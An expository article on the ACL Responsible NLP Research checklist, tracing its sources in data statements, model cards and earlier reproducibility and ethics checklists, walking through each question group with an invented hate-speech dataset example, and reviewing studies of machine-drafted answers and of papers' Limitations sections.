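# The Responsible NLP Research checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics

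## Where the checklist came from

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and studies computer systems for human language. It runs the field's main conferences, including its annual meeting (also called ACL), EMNLP and NAACL. Authors first submit a paper to a central reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review (ARR), and then commit the reviewed paper to one of the conferences.

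Since December 2021, everyone who submits to ACL Rolling Review (ARR) has had to complete the Responsible NLP Research checklist. Group A applies to all papers and covers limitations and risks. Group B covers the artifacts (code, data and models) that a paper uses or creates, group C covers computational experiments, group D covers human annotators and participants, and group E covers AI assistants. Authors who answer Yes to a question give the section of the paper that holds the information, and those who answer No give a reason or supply what is missing. ARR accepts a No with a proper justification, because the questions are about how transparent the authors are with the reader.

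Little on the checklist was new in 2021. Some of it comes from 2018 proposals for describing datasets and models, and much of the rest comes from checklists that conference organisers had been trying out since 2018.

### Describing data and models

A speech recogniser works better for speakers who resemble the people in its training data, but a developer who deploys it elsewhere may not be able to find out who those people were. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) uses the term "emergent bias" for failures that occur when a system designed for one population is used with another. It distinguishes this from pre-existing bias, which a system picks up from society through its data. For example, one sentiment analysis system underrated reviews of Mexican restaurants because the word "Mexican" often appeared near negative words in the web text used to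 build it. Researchers could diagnose the fault only because they knew where the text came from. Papers often omitted such information. In surveys of EACL 2009 and ACL 2015, between 33% and 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

Bender and Friedman's remedy, the data statement, is a structured description of a language dataset in nine parts. The curation rationale explains which texts the curators chose and why. The language variety part gives a standard tag such as en-US and a prose description, since dialects can differ in ways that matter to an algorithm. The speaker demographic covers age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status, the number of speakers and any disordered speech. The annotator demographic covers much the same for the people who labelled the data, plus their training, because annotators' backgrounds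 affect how they perceive what they label. The speech situation covers the time and place, whether the language is spoken, signed or written, how spontaneous and interactive it is, and its intended audience. Text characteristics are genre and topic. Recording quality applies to audio and video. The last two parts are a section for any other relevant information and an appendix with the data statements of any source datasets.

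Bender and Friedman tried this out on an existing set of about 19,000 tweets labeled for hate speech. The curators had searched Twitter for contentious terms, so their choice of terms determined which kinds of hate speech the set contained. About 23% of the tweets reacted to a single Australian television show. Of the 16 expert annotators, 13 were women and 12 had Danish as their only native language. Only country of residence was available for the 1,065 crowdworkers. These details give reason for caution about using the tweets to build a general detector of abuse. Bender and Friedman stated which facts were unavailable because they considered an explicit gap more informative than silence. An ARR author who answers No and explains why does much the same.

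The long form of a data statement belongs in the paper that presents a dataset and in the documentation of systems. Papers that only train, tune or test on the dataset need a short form of 60 to 100 words that points to the long one. Bender and Friedman estimated that a data statement takes two to three hours to write once the information is available. Collecting the demographic information can take much longer.

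Bender and Friedman argued for the benefits of data statements with two worked examples and some invented scenarios, and they conceded that nobody could test the effects in advance. In one scenario, the ACL adopts a strict standard in 2028 and makes data statements compulsory. Fewer papers from under-represented regions then appear, because organisers reject them for missing or insufficient statements. Other researchers stop making new datasets and reuse old ones whose statements they can copy. Bender and Friedman therefore wanted data statements to be widely used before any standard was set, with mentoring for newcomers. The ACL's actual requirement came before 2028 and was far looser. ARR lists data statements among four documentation toolkits that authors may find useful.

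The schema has since grown. *Data Statements* (McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman, 2024) describes a three-day online workshop in May 2020 at which 38 practitioners from 16 countries, with 29 datasets between them, drafted statements and interviewed one another about the drafts. Participants used the "recording quality" element for problems it wasn't meant to cover, such as errors in scanned text and dead links, so the team broadened it into "capture quality". Version 2, released in 2021, has 15 elements, including a new one for limitations. McMillan-Major and colleagues also advised against generating the statements automatically because they think automation distances authors from their data.

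Version 3 has 17 elements, adding distribution and maintenance. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, also make it a planning tool. They recommend drafting the data statement before collecting any data and consulting the language community early about demographic categories. An executive summary now replaces the short form in papers that use the dataset.

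Other groups were working on similar ideas. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) took the idea for *Datasheets for Datasets* from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of operating characteristics and recommended uses. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), in a datasheet the makers of a dataset explain why they built it, what it contains, how they gathered, cleaned and labelled the data, which uses they intend and which they rule out, and how they will distribute and update it. Datasheets suit any kind of dataset, so they are less specific about dialect, speakers and annotators than data statements are.

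*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that each trained model be released with a model card, a document of one or two pages. Its nine sections are model details, intended use, factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations. In the intended use section, developers also list uses they rule out, for instance "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens".

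The most demanding part of a model card is the quantitative analysis. Developers should report results separately for each relevant group of people, and for combinations of groups, because an average can hide a failure. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors for discriminating against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women and many Black people, and overlooked that the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in the factories. The requirements for training data are less strict, and developers who cannot disclose the data need only give minimal information, such as how it is distributed over the relevant groups. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), an analysis of some 32,000 model cards, found that having a card had a moderate effect on how often people downloaded a model.

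### Checklists for experiments and ethics

A checklist takes less effort than data statements and model cards, which have to be written out, and is easier for a conference to require. Joelle Pineau of McGill University introduced one for machine learning at NeurIPS 2018, a leading conference in the field, which required it for every submission in 2019.

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) adapted the idea for NLP in *Show Your Work*. They argued that a test score alone does not show which of two models is better. Developers choose hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate, by trying many combinations and keeping the best, so a larger computing budget can lead to a higher score. On one sentiment task, with 50 random trials per model, logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets under ten trials, and a convolutional neural network overtook it as the budget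 grew. They also estimated that matching the published score of BiDAF, a question-answering model, would take 18 days on a graphics processor (GPU) under random search, a figure the BiDAF paper did not give.

They proposed reporting the score to expect from the best of *n* trials. If trials are independent, the chance that the best of *n* scores is at most *v* is the chance that a single score is at most *v*, raised to the power *n*. A developer can estimate the expectation from trials already run:

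$$\hat{E}[V^*_n] = \sum_v v\,\left(\hat{P}(V \le v)^n - \hat{P}(V < v)^n\right)$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the share of observed scores that meet the condition. If four trials score 30, 34, 36 and 40%, the formula gives 37% for *n* = 2. Averaging the best score over the six distinct pairs gives 37.7%. The formula's result is lower because it allows the same trial to be counted twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimator is biased, with errors that tend to be negative, and derived an unbiased alternative.

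The ACL conferences adopted the simpler half of the paper, a list of things to report, which the objection did not concern. The list included the computing infrastructure, the average runtime, the data splits, the validation score corresponding to each test score and a link to the code. For hyperparameter searches, it also included the bounds, the number of trials, the method and the best values. Dodge and colleagues checked fifty random papers from EMNLP 2018 against the list, and none reported everything. 92% gave their data splits and 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, but only 30% reported code, 18% the infrastructure and 8% the search bounds.

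From EMNLP 2020 onwards, authors completed a version of the Reproducibility Checklist when they submitted papers. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, describe its purpose as reminding authors of key information. NAACL's 2021 *Reproducibility Checklist* also had an item for the number of parameters in each model. In *NLP Reproducibility Checklist V1.2*, Dodge adopted several dataset items from McGill University's *The Machine Learning Reproducibility Checklist* (2020) and added one for the name of the language, which older conference papers often omitted. The ACL 2021 organisers told authors in the *Reproducibility FAQs* that no checklist could cover everything needed to reproduce all papers.

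The ethics questions have a different origin. The NeurIPS 2020 chairs had authors write a section on broader impact and set up a separate review track for papers flagged for ethical concerns. A year later their successors, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), announced a checklist in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*. NeurIPS (2021) presented it as a consolidation of the 2020 effort. One of the first questions in the template, NeurIPS's *Checklist*, is "Did you describe the limitations of your work?"

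NLP had a problem of its own because it relies on other people's writing. In *Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?*, Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) set out the principles that most researchers would accept for using such text and showed how they conflict. Reproducibility requires sharing data, but privacy and copyright restrict it. Twitter allowed researchers to pass on only the identifiers of tweets, which left users in control of their posts but ruled out anonymisation and meant that datasets shrank as posts disappeared. Longer passages are almost impossible to anonymise anyway, since a web search may identify the author. The law also varies by country. In 2021, a researcher in Japan could publish a dataset built on Hemingway's works, but a researcher in the United States could not.

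Rogers and colleagues were especially concerned about a loophole in European data protection law, which can exempt researchers from some duties towards the people in their data. If the researchers then release the data, or a model derived from it, under a licence that permits commercial use, companies obtain something they could not legally have obtained on their own.

Rogers and colleagues did not think the field could leave all this to university ethics boards. They cited a finding that fewer than 0.8% of NLP studies since 2006 had sought approval from such a board, and they noted that boards in the United States are discouraged from weighing the long-term impact of research. They proposed a voluntary checklist, to be published with the paper as an appendix, covering the legal basis for using data, the collection protocol, safe use and safe reuse. The checklist makes authors state their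 reasoning but does not settle what pay is fair or which data count as sensitive. Rogers and colleagues hoped that shared norms would develop from the accumulated answers, a modest aim but probably a realistic one for a society whose members work under dozens of legal systems.

### One list instead of several

By the autumn of 2021, ARR was pointing authors to separate ethics and reproducibility checklists. It strongly encouraged them to complete both, but they did not upload their answers, so reviewers could not see them. The three program chairs of NAACL 2022, Marine Carpuat, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and Ivan Vladimir Meza Ruiz, worked with Jesse Dodge and ARR's editors in chief to combine the lists. Anna Rogers, Margot Mieskes and the ACL Ethics Committee also gave input.

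The chairs explained their reasons for the checklist in NAACL's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*. Organisers of earlier conferences had told them that reviewers flagged papers for ethics review inconsistently, unclearly and too late, in a process detached from the technical review. The chairs wanted authors to answer a common set of questions at submission so that every reviewer would have the same information from the start. The requirement took effect with the December 2021 deadline, as ACL Rolling Review announced in *Arr Changes December* (2021). Reviewers' forms also went from one ethics question to three.

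The chairs named three main sources: the NeurIPS 2021 checklist, the data-use checklist of Rogers and colleagues, and the Reproducibility Checklist that grew out of *Show Your Work*. The clearest borrowings are these:

| Current question | Closest earlier text |
|---|---|
| A1, limitations | NeurIPS, in identical words |
| A2, risks | NeurIPS, which had "potential negative societal impacts" |
| B2 to B4: licences, intended use, personal data | Rogers and colleagues, whose sentences recur in ARR's guidance |
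| B5, documentation of artifacts | Data statements, datasheets and model cards |
| B6, dataset statistics and splits | Dodge |
| C1 to C3: computing budget, hyperparameters, summary statistics | Dodge and colleagues and the Reproducibility Checklist |
| D1, instructions to annotators | NeurIPS, in almost the same words; Dodge has a related item |
| D4 and D5: ethics approval, annotator demographics | Rogers and colleagues; for D5 also Bender and Friedman |

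ARR later added Group E, on AI assistants, and it has no counterpart in these sources. The guidance to C3 still lists expected validation performance as one of several options.

The checklist's format has changed more than its contents. Until February 2024, authors completed it as a separate PDF; since then, they have answered the questions in the submission form. Rogers revised the checklist for the October 2024 reviewing cycle after discussions with ARR's board. Starting with EMNLP 2025, the answers are published as an appendix to each accepted paper.

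## Answering the questions on data, computation, annotators and AI assistance

The checklist has 23 questions: five parent questions and 18 subquestions. Authors answer each with Yes, No or N/A (not applicable). The subquestions under a parent question, such as "Did you run computational experiments?", apply only if the answer to it is Yes. According to Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, authors who answer No or N/A to a parent question don't have to provide anything more for that group. Those who answer Yes must give a section number for every Yes to a subquestion and a justification for every No. N/A needs no explanation, so it is the easiest answer to misuse.

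ACL Rolling Review (ARR) accepts a No with a suitable justification, for example that the authors could not find the licence of a dataset they used. It rejects submissions without review ("desk-rejects" them) if the authors systematically fail to give sections or reasons. Since December 2024, ARR may also desk-reject a submission for misleading answers, or for answering Yes to every question regardless of whether it is relevant to the paper.

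Some published checklists are nevertheless nearly empty. Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues (2026) answered A1 and left every later box blank in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* attached to their survey, *NLP for Social Good*. A survey may well involve no experiments or annotators, but readers cannot tell from a blank whether a question did not apply or the authors never considered it.

ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Changelog* lists a new checklist form for October 2026, separate from the main submission form, in which authors can skip groups of questions that don't apply. The form opens once they have made a submission, and they can edit it until 48 hours after the deadline. ACL Rolling Review suggests submitting early, even with an unfinished PDF, so that authors see the questions while they can still act on them. That is still too late for ethics approval, which authors need to arrange before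 the research starts.

In an invented example, researchers collect 5,000 posts from an English-language web forum and pay crowdworkers to label each post as hateful or not, with three judgements per post. They train a classifier on the labels. On the checklist, they answer Yes to the parent questions of groups B, C and D.

### Group B: artifacts

In B1, authors confirm that they cited the creators of every artifact they used. For a benchmark such as GLUE, which combines several older datasets, this includes the creators of every part. Authors often cite only the benchmark, which denies credit to the people who made the data. They should also give each artifact's version and, if possible, a web address.

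B2 is about licences and terms of use. Authors name the licence of each artifact, and if they collected text from a website, they state the site's copyright position and terms of service. Some sites' terms forbid researchers to infer users' health or sexual orientation. If the people who wrote the text did not consent to its use, authors have to argue for a legal basis, such as research in the public interest under European data protection law. Anyone who repackages a dataset states both the original licence and the new one.

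Suppose the hate-speech paper also uses training data from an older dataset that came without a licence. A weak justification for answering No would be "The data are publicly available." Public availability does not settle whether others may redistribute the data or build a product on them. A good justification would be: "We found no licence in the paper or the repository, and the creators did not reply to our email. We therefore release only our own data and a script that downloads theirs." Readers then know how the team looked for a licence and how not finding one affected the release.

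Garg, Prasad and colleagues gave a weak answer of this kind in *Responsible NLP Checklist*, the form for their paper on evaluating AI-generated reviews. They answered No to B2, explaining that all the artifacts were available on GitHub and that they had cited the creators. They gave the same two sentences as their reason for B3, which is about a different subject.

Authors check that they used existing artifacts as the creators intended, and they specify the intended use of anything they release. Data obtained for research should be used only for research, and so should models derived from it. If the forum's terms allow research only, the hate-speech researchers cannot release their classifier under a licence that permits commercial moderation, even if they want companies to adopt it. Such a release would exploit the loophole that worried Rogers, Baldwin and Leins. In a careful answer, the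 researchers would also rule out particular uses, such as banning users automatically based only on the classifier's output.

B4 covers personal information and offensive content. A hate-speech dataset is meant to contain offensive posts, and ACL Rolling Review accepts that such content may be part of the research question. The authors should still describe how they looked for names, addresses and phone numbers, for instance with a script and a manual check of a sample, and what they did with the results. They could replace each user name with a one-way hash, a code that is hard to turn back into the name. Anyone with a list of the forum's members could still identify users by hashing every name on it and comparing the results, unless the authors first mixed in a secret value. "We removed user names" is a poor answer for data of this kind. If the posts remain searchable, the authors should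 also discuss what harm could follow and how they limit it.

In B5, authors point to documentation of their artifacts. A data statement or model card is enough. They name the language even if it is English and the benchmark is famous. B6 covers statistics such as the number of examples and the sizes of the training, development and test sets. The invented paper has 3,500 training posts, 500 development posts and 1,000 test posts. It should also give the share of hateful posts, because if only a tenth are hateful, a classifier that never flags anything is 90% accurate.

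### Group C: computational experiments

C1 covers the number of parameters in each model, the total computing budget and the infrastructure. Authors tend to overlook the word "total". ACL Rolling Review wants the budget to include all experiments, and it prefers an estimate to no figure.

In the invented paper, the authors train the final classifier with three random seeds, the starting values for the random choices made in training. Each run takes five hours on four GPUs, so the final runs use 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 GPU-hours. Before that, they tried 20 combinations of hyperparameters for three hours each on the same four GPUs, using another 20 × 4 × 3 = 240 GPU-hours. If they report only the final runs, they disclose a fifth of the 300 GPU-hours they used, and another group that plans for 60 GPU-hours to develop a similar classifier will run out long before it finds good settings.

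For C2, authors report how they arrived at those settings, including how they preprocessed the data, how they chose the final model, what the search covered and which values came out best. Manual tuning and runs stopped early also count as search. Authors also state which data they tuned on. In the hate-speech paper, choosing among the 20 combinations by their scores on the 1,000 test posts would make the reported accuracy too high, because it would favor settings that happened to suit those posts.

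In C3, authors report the variation in their results and state whether each figure is a mean, a maximum or a single run. Suppose the three seeds give accuracies of 84, 85 and 86%. Reporting only "86%" would be accurate for one run but misleading about the method. Authors could instead write "mean 85%, range 84 to 86%, three seeds".

The size of the test set matters too, and seeds do not reveal its effect. One of the methods ARR suggests is the Clopper–Pearson interval. If a classifier gets *k* of *n* test items right, the ends of the 95% interval are the accuracies $p_L$ and $p_U$ for which

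$$P(X \ge k \mid n, p_L) = 0.025 \quad\text{and}\quad P(X \le k \mid n, p_U) = 0.025,$$

where *X* is the number of correct answers in *n* independent trials. Below $p_L$, a result as good as the observed one would be very unlikely, and above $p_U$ a result as bad would be. For 85 correct out of 100, the interval runs from about 76% to 91%. For 850 out of 1,000, it runs from about 83% to 87%. A true accuracy of 80% is therefore compatible with the smaller test but not with the larger. The interval covers only the luck of which posts ended up in the test set, so the authors should report it for a single trained model and give the variation across seeds separately.

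For C4, authors report the version and settings of the existing software packages they used. ARR's example is ROUGE, which measures how much a generated summary overlaps with a reference summary, because different implementations give slightly different scores. Settings can change a score much more. Suppose the invented classifier has an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.60 on hateful posts and 0.95 on the rest, and a tenth of the posts are hateful. The unweighted average of the two classes is 0.775, while the average weighted by class size is 0.915. If an author writes only "F1, computed with a standard library", readers can't tell which average was used.

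Poor answers in this group often combine a Yes with a vague location. Garg and colleagues cited "Section 3, 4 and 5" for all four questions in group C and for three in group B. Those sections may well contain the information, but a reviewer who wants the number of GPU-hours has to search most of the paper.

### Group D: annotators and participants

For D1, authors supply the full instructions they gave to participants, with screenshots and any warnings about risk. In the invented paper, the crowdworkers read hate speech for hours, so they should have learned this from the instructions before accepting the work. The instructions also define the labels. Other researchers cannot interpret the label "hateful" without knowing, for instance, whether the workers were told to count insults against politicians.

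D2 covers recruitment and pay. Authors name the crowdsourcing platform or describe the students who took part, give the amount paid per task, and explain how they estimated the time needed and why the resulting wage was fair. In the hate-speech paper, annotators received $900 for 15,000 judgements, or six cents each. At 20 seconds per judgement, the work takes about 83 hours and pays $10.80 an hour. At 30 seconds, it takes 125 hours and pays $7.20. The claim to have paid a fair wage thus depends on a time estimate, so "We paid six cents per item" is a poor answer. A short pilot with people outside the research team would give a better estimate than the authors' own speed.

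How much pay is enough depends on where the workers live. Rogers, Boyd-Graber and Okazaki (2023) told reviewers in *ACL'23 Peer Review Policies* that no single number counts as fair pay, and that authors must justify their choice, as they must everything else in a paper. This gives authors in poorer countries some flexibility, but it also means that two reviewers can disagree about whether the same $7.20 is fair.

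D3 is about consent, and the invented paper involves two groups of people. The crowdworkers can consent if the instructions explain how the authors will use their judgements. A complete answer also has to cover the forum users who wrote the 5,000 posts. They probably never heard of the project, so for them the authors have to go back to the legal basis they gave in B2.

In D4, authors state whether an ethics review board approved the protocol for collecting the data or declared it exempt. They leave out their institution's name in the version for peer review to stay anonymous. If researchers have no such board, *ACL Policy on Publication Ethics* (Cahill, Derczynski and Jaidka, 2024) requires them to justify their safeguards by recognised standards such as the Declaration of Helsinki, so a No with an explanation is more useful than N/A. Garg and colleagues answered Yes to the parent question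 on human annotators and participants but N/A to D4, so readers cannot tell whether no board existed, a board had waived review, or nobody had sought review.

D5 covers the annotators' basic demographics and locations. ARR prefers self-reported characteristics, and authors who inferred them have to explain how. The team writing the hate-speech paper should collect this information during annotation, because crowdworkers are hard to find again later.

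### Group E: AI assistance

The question about AI writing assistants, A4, is newer than the others. The program chairs of ACL 2023 added it to the checklist after ChatGPT appeared shortly before the conference. In the policy that introduced it, ACL (2023) pointed to factual errors in generated text and possible plagiarism of the models' training data. Reviewers are volunteers and might want assurance that they need not check for these problems as well. The chairs hoped the question would make authors reflect and help the field establish norms, and they did not intend it to trigger automatic rejection.

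The policy distinguished six uses of AI assistance. Authors did not have to disclose predictive typing or the use of a model to polish their own wording. They could use a model to search for literature as long as they read what it found. They could also let it write text about well-known ideas if they marked the passage and checked it for accuracy and missing citations. If a model suggested a new idea, they were to acknowledge this and look for an earlier source, since the idea most likely came from another person's work. The chairs discouraged using a model for both new ideas and the text presenting them, because anyone who contributed both would be a co-author, and a model cannot be one.

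Cahill and colleagues carried the six cases over into the ACL's general policy but slightly narrowed the exemption for "tools that only assist with language", which now covers only tools that assist with proofreading. An author may still have a chatbot rewrite a clumsy paragraph but should disclose it. The checklist question, which used to cover writing, now covers research, coding and writing, and has its own group. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to disclose any use of AI assistants and its scope in the checklist and to put the details in the acknowledgements. In an anonymous submission, the acknowledgements may contain only those details.

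None of these rules specify what a disclosure should contain, and the answers often leave out what researchers expect. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, asked 109 computer scientists to rate how necessary disclosure is for 21 research tasks. The respondents considered it most necessary for generating synthetic data, developing theoretical frameworks and proposing hypotheses, and rarely necessary for improving readability. They also thought it more necessary when the human did little of the work. In practice, authors mostly disclosed using AI to polish text and edit code. About 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 had a disclosure, but 98% of those disclosures did not state that the authors take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, which respondents consistently expected.

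For the hate-speech paper, "We used ChatGPT for grammar" would be a poor answer if the authors had also used a model to choose the search terms for collecting posts, because it would omit the use that shaped the dataset. In a good answer, the authors would name the model, say that it proposed 40 terms and they kept 25, cite the section that lists the terms, and accept responsibility for the selection.

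### Drafting the answers by machine

Since most of the answers are section numbers, a language model that can read the paper should be able to draft them. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues built a tool for this at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The current version, described in *ConfReady* (2025), uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a document for relevant passages and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer.

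Authors upload the paper as a PDF or, preferably, as its typesetting source file. ConfReady splits the text by section and adds to each passage a short generated summary of its role in the paper. For each checklist question, it searches the passages by meaning and by exact words, merges the two rankings, and has a language model reorder the results. It then gives the model the best passages, the question and ARR's guidance. The model returns an answer, a justification and a section name, which it can choose only from those in the paper. Authors edit the drafts and must go through each group before downloading the result. They answer the question on AI assistance themselves.

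To test ConfReady, Galarnyk and colleagues collected 1,975 papers from ACL 2023, which had published authors' answers as a pilot. Of these papers, 34 had no checklist, 114 had a blank one, 53 cited no section in theirs, and 23 answered Yes to everything. Only 123 disclosed AI use in writing. The team then compared ConfReady's draft answers with the authors' own for 93 long papers. With the tool's full search procedure, 78 to 82% of the answers matched, depending on the language model and the publication track. When the models received the whole paper instead, 76 to 82% matched, so the search procedure adds little accuracy.

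It is hard to tell how good 80% agreement is, because the team did not report the score of a program that always answers Yes, which could be high if most authors do the same. Agreement with the authors is also a doubtful standard, since the authors may be wrong. Agreement was lowest on C1, and in the disagreements that the team examined, the authors had answered Yes and the model No. The model required parameters, budget and infrastructure, while the authors had reported only some of these and almost always left out the computing budget. Judged by the wording of the question, the model was often right, but it was not reliable. In one of the four published examples, it justified its answer to C1 by the lack of information on hyperparameters, which C2 covers.

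An earlier user study did not test reflection either. Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues (2024), in *ACL Ready*, had 13 students try the first version, which took an average of 44 seconds to produce its answers. Twelve found it useful and easy to use, and ten got the information they expected. But the students tried it on randomly chosen published papers by other people, so they had no decisions of their own to reconsider.

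Whether machine drafting defeats the purpose of the checklist depends on when and how authors use it. If a tool is run only on the finished paper, it is too late to change what the crowdworkers earned or whether anyone asked for their consent. The tool also cannot determine why something is missing. A generated justification such as "the text does not mention a licence" only repeats the No. A proper justification needs facts that only the authors have, such as that they wrote to the creators and got no reply. McMillan-Major and colleagues raised a similar objection to automated data statements.

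The disagreements over C1 suggest that authors could make better use of the tool by answering the questions themselves first, then running it on a draft of the paper and checking where its answer is No and theirs is Yes. In the invented paper, that could expose the missing 240 GPU-hours while the authors still have the logs. Authors who accept 18 drafted answers in under a minute will have a tidier checklist than authors who only write Yes, but they won't have thought any more about the questions.

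## Writing about limitations and risks, and how the answers are judged

Even researchers who write surveys or theoretical papers have to answer the two questions in group A: whether they described the limitations of their work (A1) and whether they discussed its potential risks (A2).

### The Limitations section

For A1, ACL Rolling Review (ARR) asks authors to name the strong assumptions behind their results and consider what happens if those assumptions fail. Authors should also limit their claims to what they tested, which may be a few datasets, one language or a few runs. They should mention conditions that affect performance, and ARR gives the example of a speech-to-text system that cannot reliably caption online lectures because it fails on technical jargon. Authors who analyse bias in a model should state which definition of bias they use and why.

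The checklist question left authors free to put all this anywhere in the paper. The program chairs of EMNLP 2022 required every submission to have a section titled "Limitations", which did not count towards the page limit. They also asked reviewers not to reject a paper for the limitations it listed unless they had a really good reason. In their message in ACL's *The 2022 Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the chairs called the effect positive overall, since most papers had the section and many of the sections were informative. They desk-rejected 225 of the 4,190 submissions that year for reasons that included missing Limitations sections and breaches of the rules on anonymity, multiple submission and formatting, but did not report how many were rejected for lacking the section.

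ACL 2023 kept the requirement, and ARR adopted it in December 2023. ARR's call for papers requires both long and short papers to have a section titled "Limitations" at the end, before the references, and ARR desk-rejects papers without one. ARR's checklist guidelines still contain an older remark that information about limitations could be part of the conclusion, but the call for papers takes precedence. Authors can answer No to other checklist questions and give a reason, but ARR would desk-reject a paper for which No was the truthful answer to A1.

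The limitations section doesn't count toward the page limit, so authors may be tempted to use it for extra material. ARR therefore forbids new methods, analyses or results there and may desk-reject papers that include them. In the invented hate-speech paper, the section can mention that the classifier misses sarcasm, but an experiment on sarcastic posts has to go in the main text.

For *What Limits Us?* (2026), Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues collected the Limitations sections of 16,067 papers from ACL and EMNLP between 2020 and 2025. While the section was voluntary, fewer than 10% of papers had one. The share rose to 97.8% at EMNLP 2022 and 100% at EMNLP 2025. Of the 15,944 papers accepted under the rule requiring it, 95 lacked the section, and 45 of these had no passage labelled as limitations. Thirty of the 95 appeared at EMNLP 2022, in the rule's first year.

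### What authors disclose

To find out what the sections contain, Thaeprasit and colleagues used a language model to split each one into short statements and label every statement with a type of limitation or another kind of content, such as future work. The researchers revised the list of types as new ones turned up. On 150 papers that people had also labelled, the model's labels had an F1 score of 0.80 against the human consensus, and they differed from the annotators' labels about as much as the annotators' labels differed from one another.

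In 2020, about 30% of the limitations sections mentioned the limited scope of the study. By 2025, more than 65% did, and the fastest-growing limitation of this type was having tested only models of certain sizes. Weaknesses of the method itself were mentioned less often after 2021. Limited scope overtook them almost exactly when the rule took effect, but Thaeprasit and colleagues do not attribute the change to the rule, because large language models spread through the field at the same time. The comparison also calls for caution because, by their counts, fewer than 300 of the sections date from before the rule, when writing one was voluntary.

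Since the rule began, the median section has had 138 to 150 words, while the average number of different types of limitation per section rose from 1.6 at ACL 2020 to 3.0 at EMNLP 2025. That leaves roughly 50 words for each type, which is enough to name a limitation but seldom enough to explain its consequences. The sections are also similar across research areas, with about 97% of the combinations of area and limitation not differing significantly from the average. Papers on human-centered NLP did mention societal and ethical risks almost six times as often as expected, and papers on summarization often listed their reliance on automatic metrics. Some other differences may have been missed, because making 1,160 comparisons at once requires a strict statistical correction.

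Authors also tend to soften the limitations they report. When the statement after a limitation is of a different kind, it is a plan for future work in 40% of cases, compared with 33% if the statements in each section were in random order. Thaeprasit and colleagues call this a "soft landing". Statements about strong results also come directly before limitations more often than chance would predict. These differences are modest, and the order of statements cannot prove that authors meant to soften anything. In 90 papers from 2025, the model found no limitation in the section. The researchers read these sections and found that some contained only proposals for future work. A sentence such as "Extending the method to other languages remains future work" implies, but does not state, that the study covered only English.

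Faizullah, Urlana and Mishra (2024) read the limitations of 60 papers for *LimGen* and found that many authors presented future prospects as limitations. In more than half of the papers, though, readers could not easily have worked out the limitation from the rest of the text. This is a good argument for the section, since authors know things about their experiments that careful readers cannot infer.

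An empty limitation for the hate-speech paper would be: "Our data are in English only. In future work, we will add other languages and larger models." Thousands of papers could say the same. A useful limitation would be: "All posts come from one forum, and the crowdworkers saw each post without the thread around it, so they probably mislabelled some sarcastic replies. The test set contains only 100 hateful posts. The classifier found 60 of them, which is compatible with a true rate between 50% and 70%. We advise against using it on other sites without new labelled data from those sites." The range is the Clopper–Pearson interval for 60 out of 100. From this, a moderator can learn where the classifier is likely to fail and how much to trust the headline figure, and another researcher can learn what to fix first.

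### Risks

ARR's examples of risks for A2 include disinformation, fake profiles, surveillance, attacks on the privacy or security of systems, unfairness to disadvantaged groups and the environmental cost of training huge models. ARR asks authors to consider the harm a technology could do when it works as intended, when it is used as intended but gives wrong results, and when it is misused, deliberately or not.

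Even if the invented classifier made no mistakes, a government could run it over the forum to find people to prosecute. It will also make mistakes in ordinary moderation. If 40 of every 100 posts it flags are harmless, a site that automatically deletes flagged posts will silence many innocent users. Some may belong to the groups the tool should protect, because people sometimes use slurs about themselves. Anyone who can query the classifier can also reword an abusive message until it passes. In response, the authors could give the model only to applicants who state their purpose and recommend that a person check each flagged post. ARR encourages authors to cite earlier work on such measures.

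One sentence giving the energy use is enough for the environmental part of the answer. If each GPU draws 400 watts, the paper's 300 GPU-hours use 120 kilowatt-hours. *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, Li and Ducel's guide for the ACL Ethics Committee, lists calculating and publishing energy use among the emerging best practices.

Benotti and Blackburn (2022) classified 90 ethics statements from ACL 2021 by whether they mentioned who benefits from the technology, who might suffer if it works or fails, and whether the harm falls disproportionately on marginalised groups. Authors can check their own drafts for the same three points, all of which are missing from a statement like "Hate-speech detection could be misused."

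Authors can reasonably answer No to the question about risks when their work is theoretical. ARR expects many papers to be foundational research without a particular application, and it encourages authors to discuss any risks they foresee. "We prove a bound on the running time of a parsing algorithm and see no path from it to a particular harmful use" is a reason that a reviewer can assess. The same reason would not hold for a theoretical paper on recovering training data from a model, because that work could lead directly to privacy violations. Authors can easily apply this allowance too broadly, and Jinnath and Zhao found that 53% of authors at EMNLP 2025 dismissed the potential risks or social impacts of their work.

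Authors can discuss risks in an optional section, which ARR recommends calling "Ethical considerations" and which also doesn't count toward the page limit. Li and Ducel prefer such a section to any list of ethical questions. They fear a list would give the impression that research is ethical once its authors have checked all the boxes. Their objection applies to A2 if authors think answering Yes is what matters and treat the discussion as a formality.

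### From the reviewer to the ethics committee

ARR asks reviewers to treat the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. It hopes the answers will serve as an FAQ, so that reviewers need not use the author response period to ask about annotators' pay or GPU-hours. ARR promises to instruct reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations, and warns authors that an unacknowledged limitation may hurt a paper more if reviewers discover it than if the authors had admitted it.

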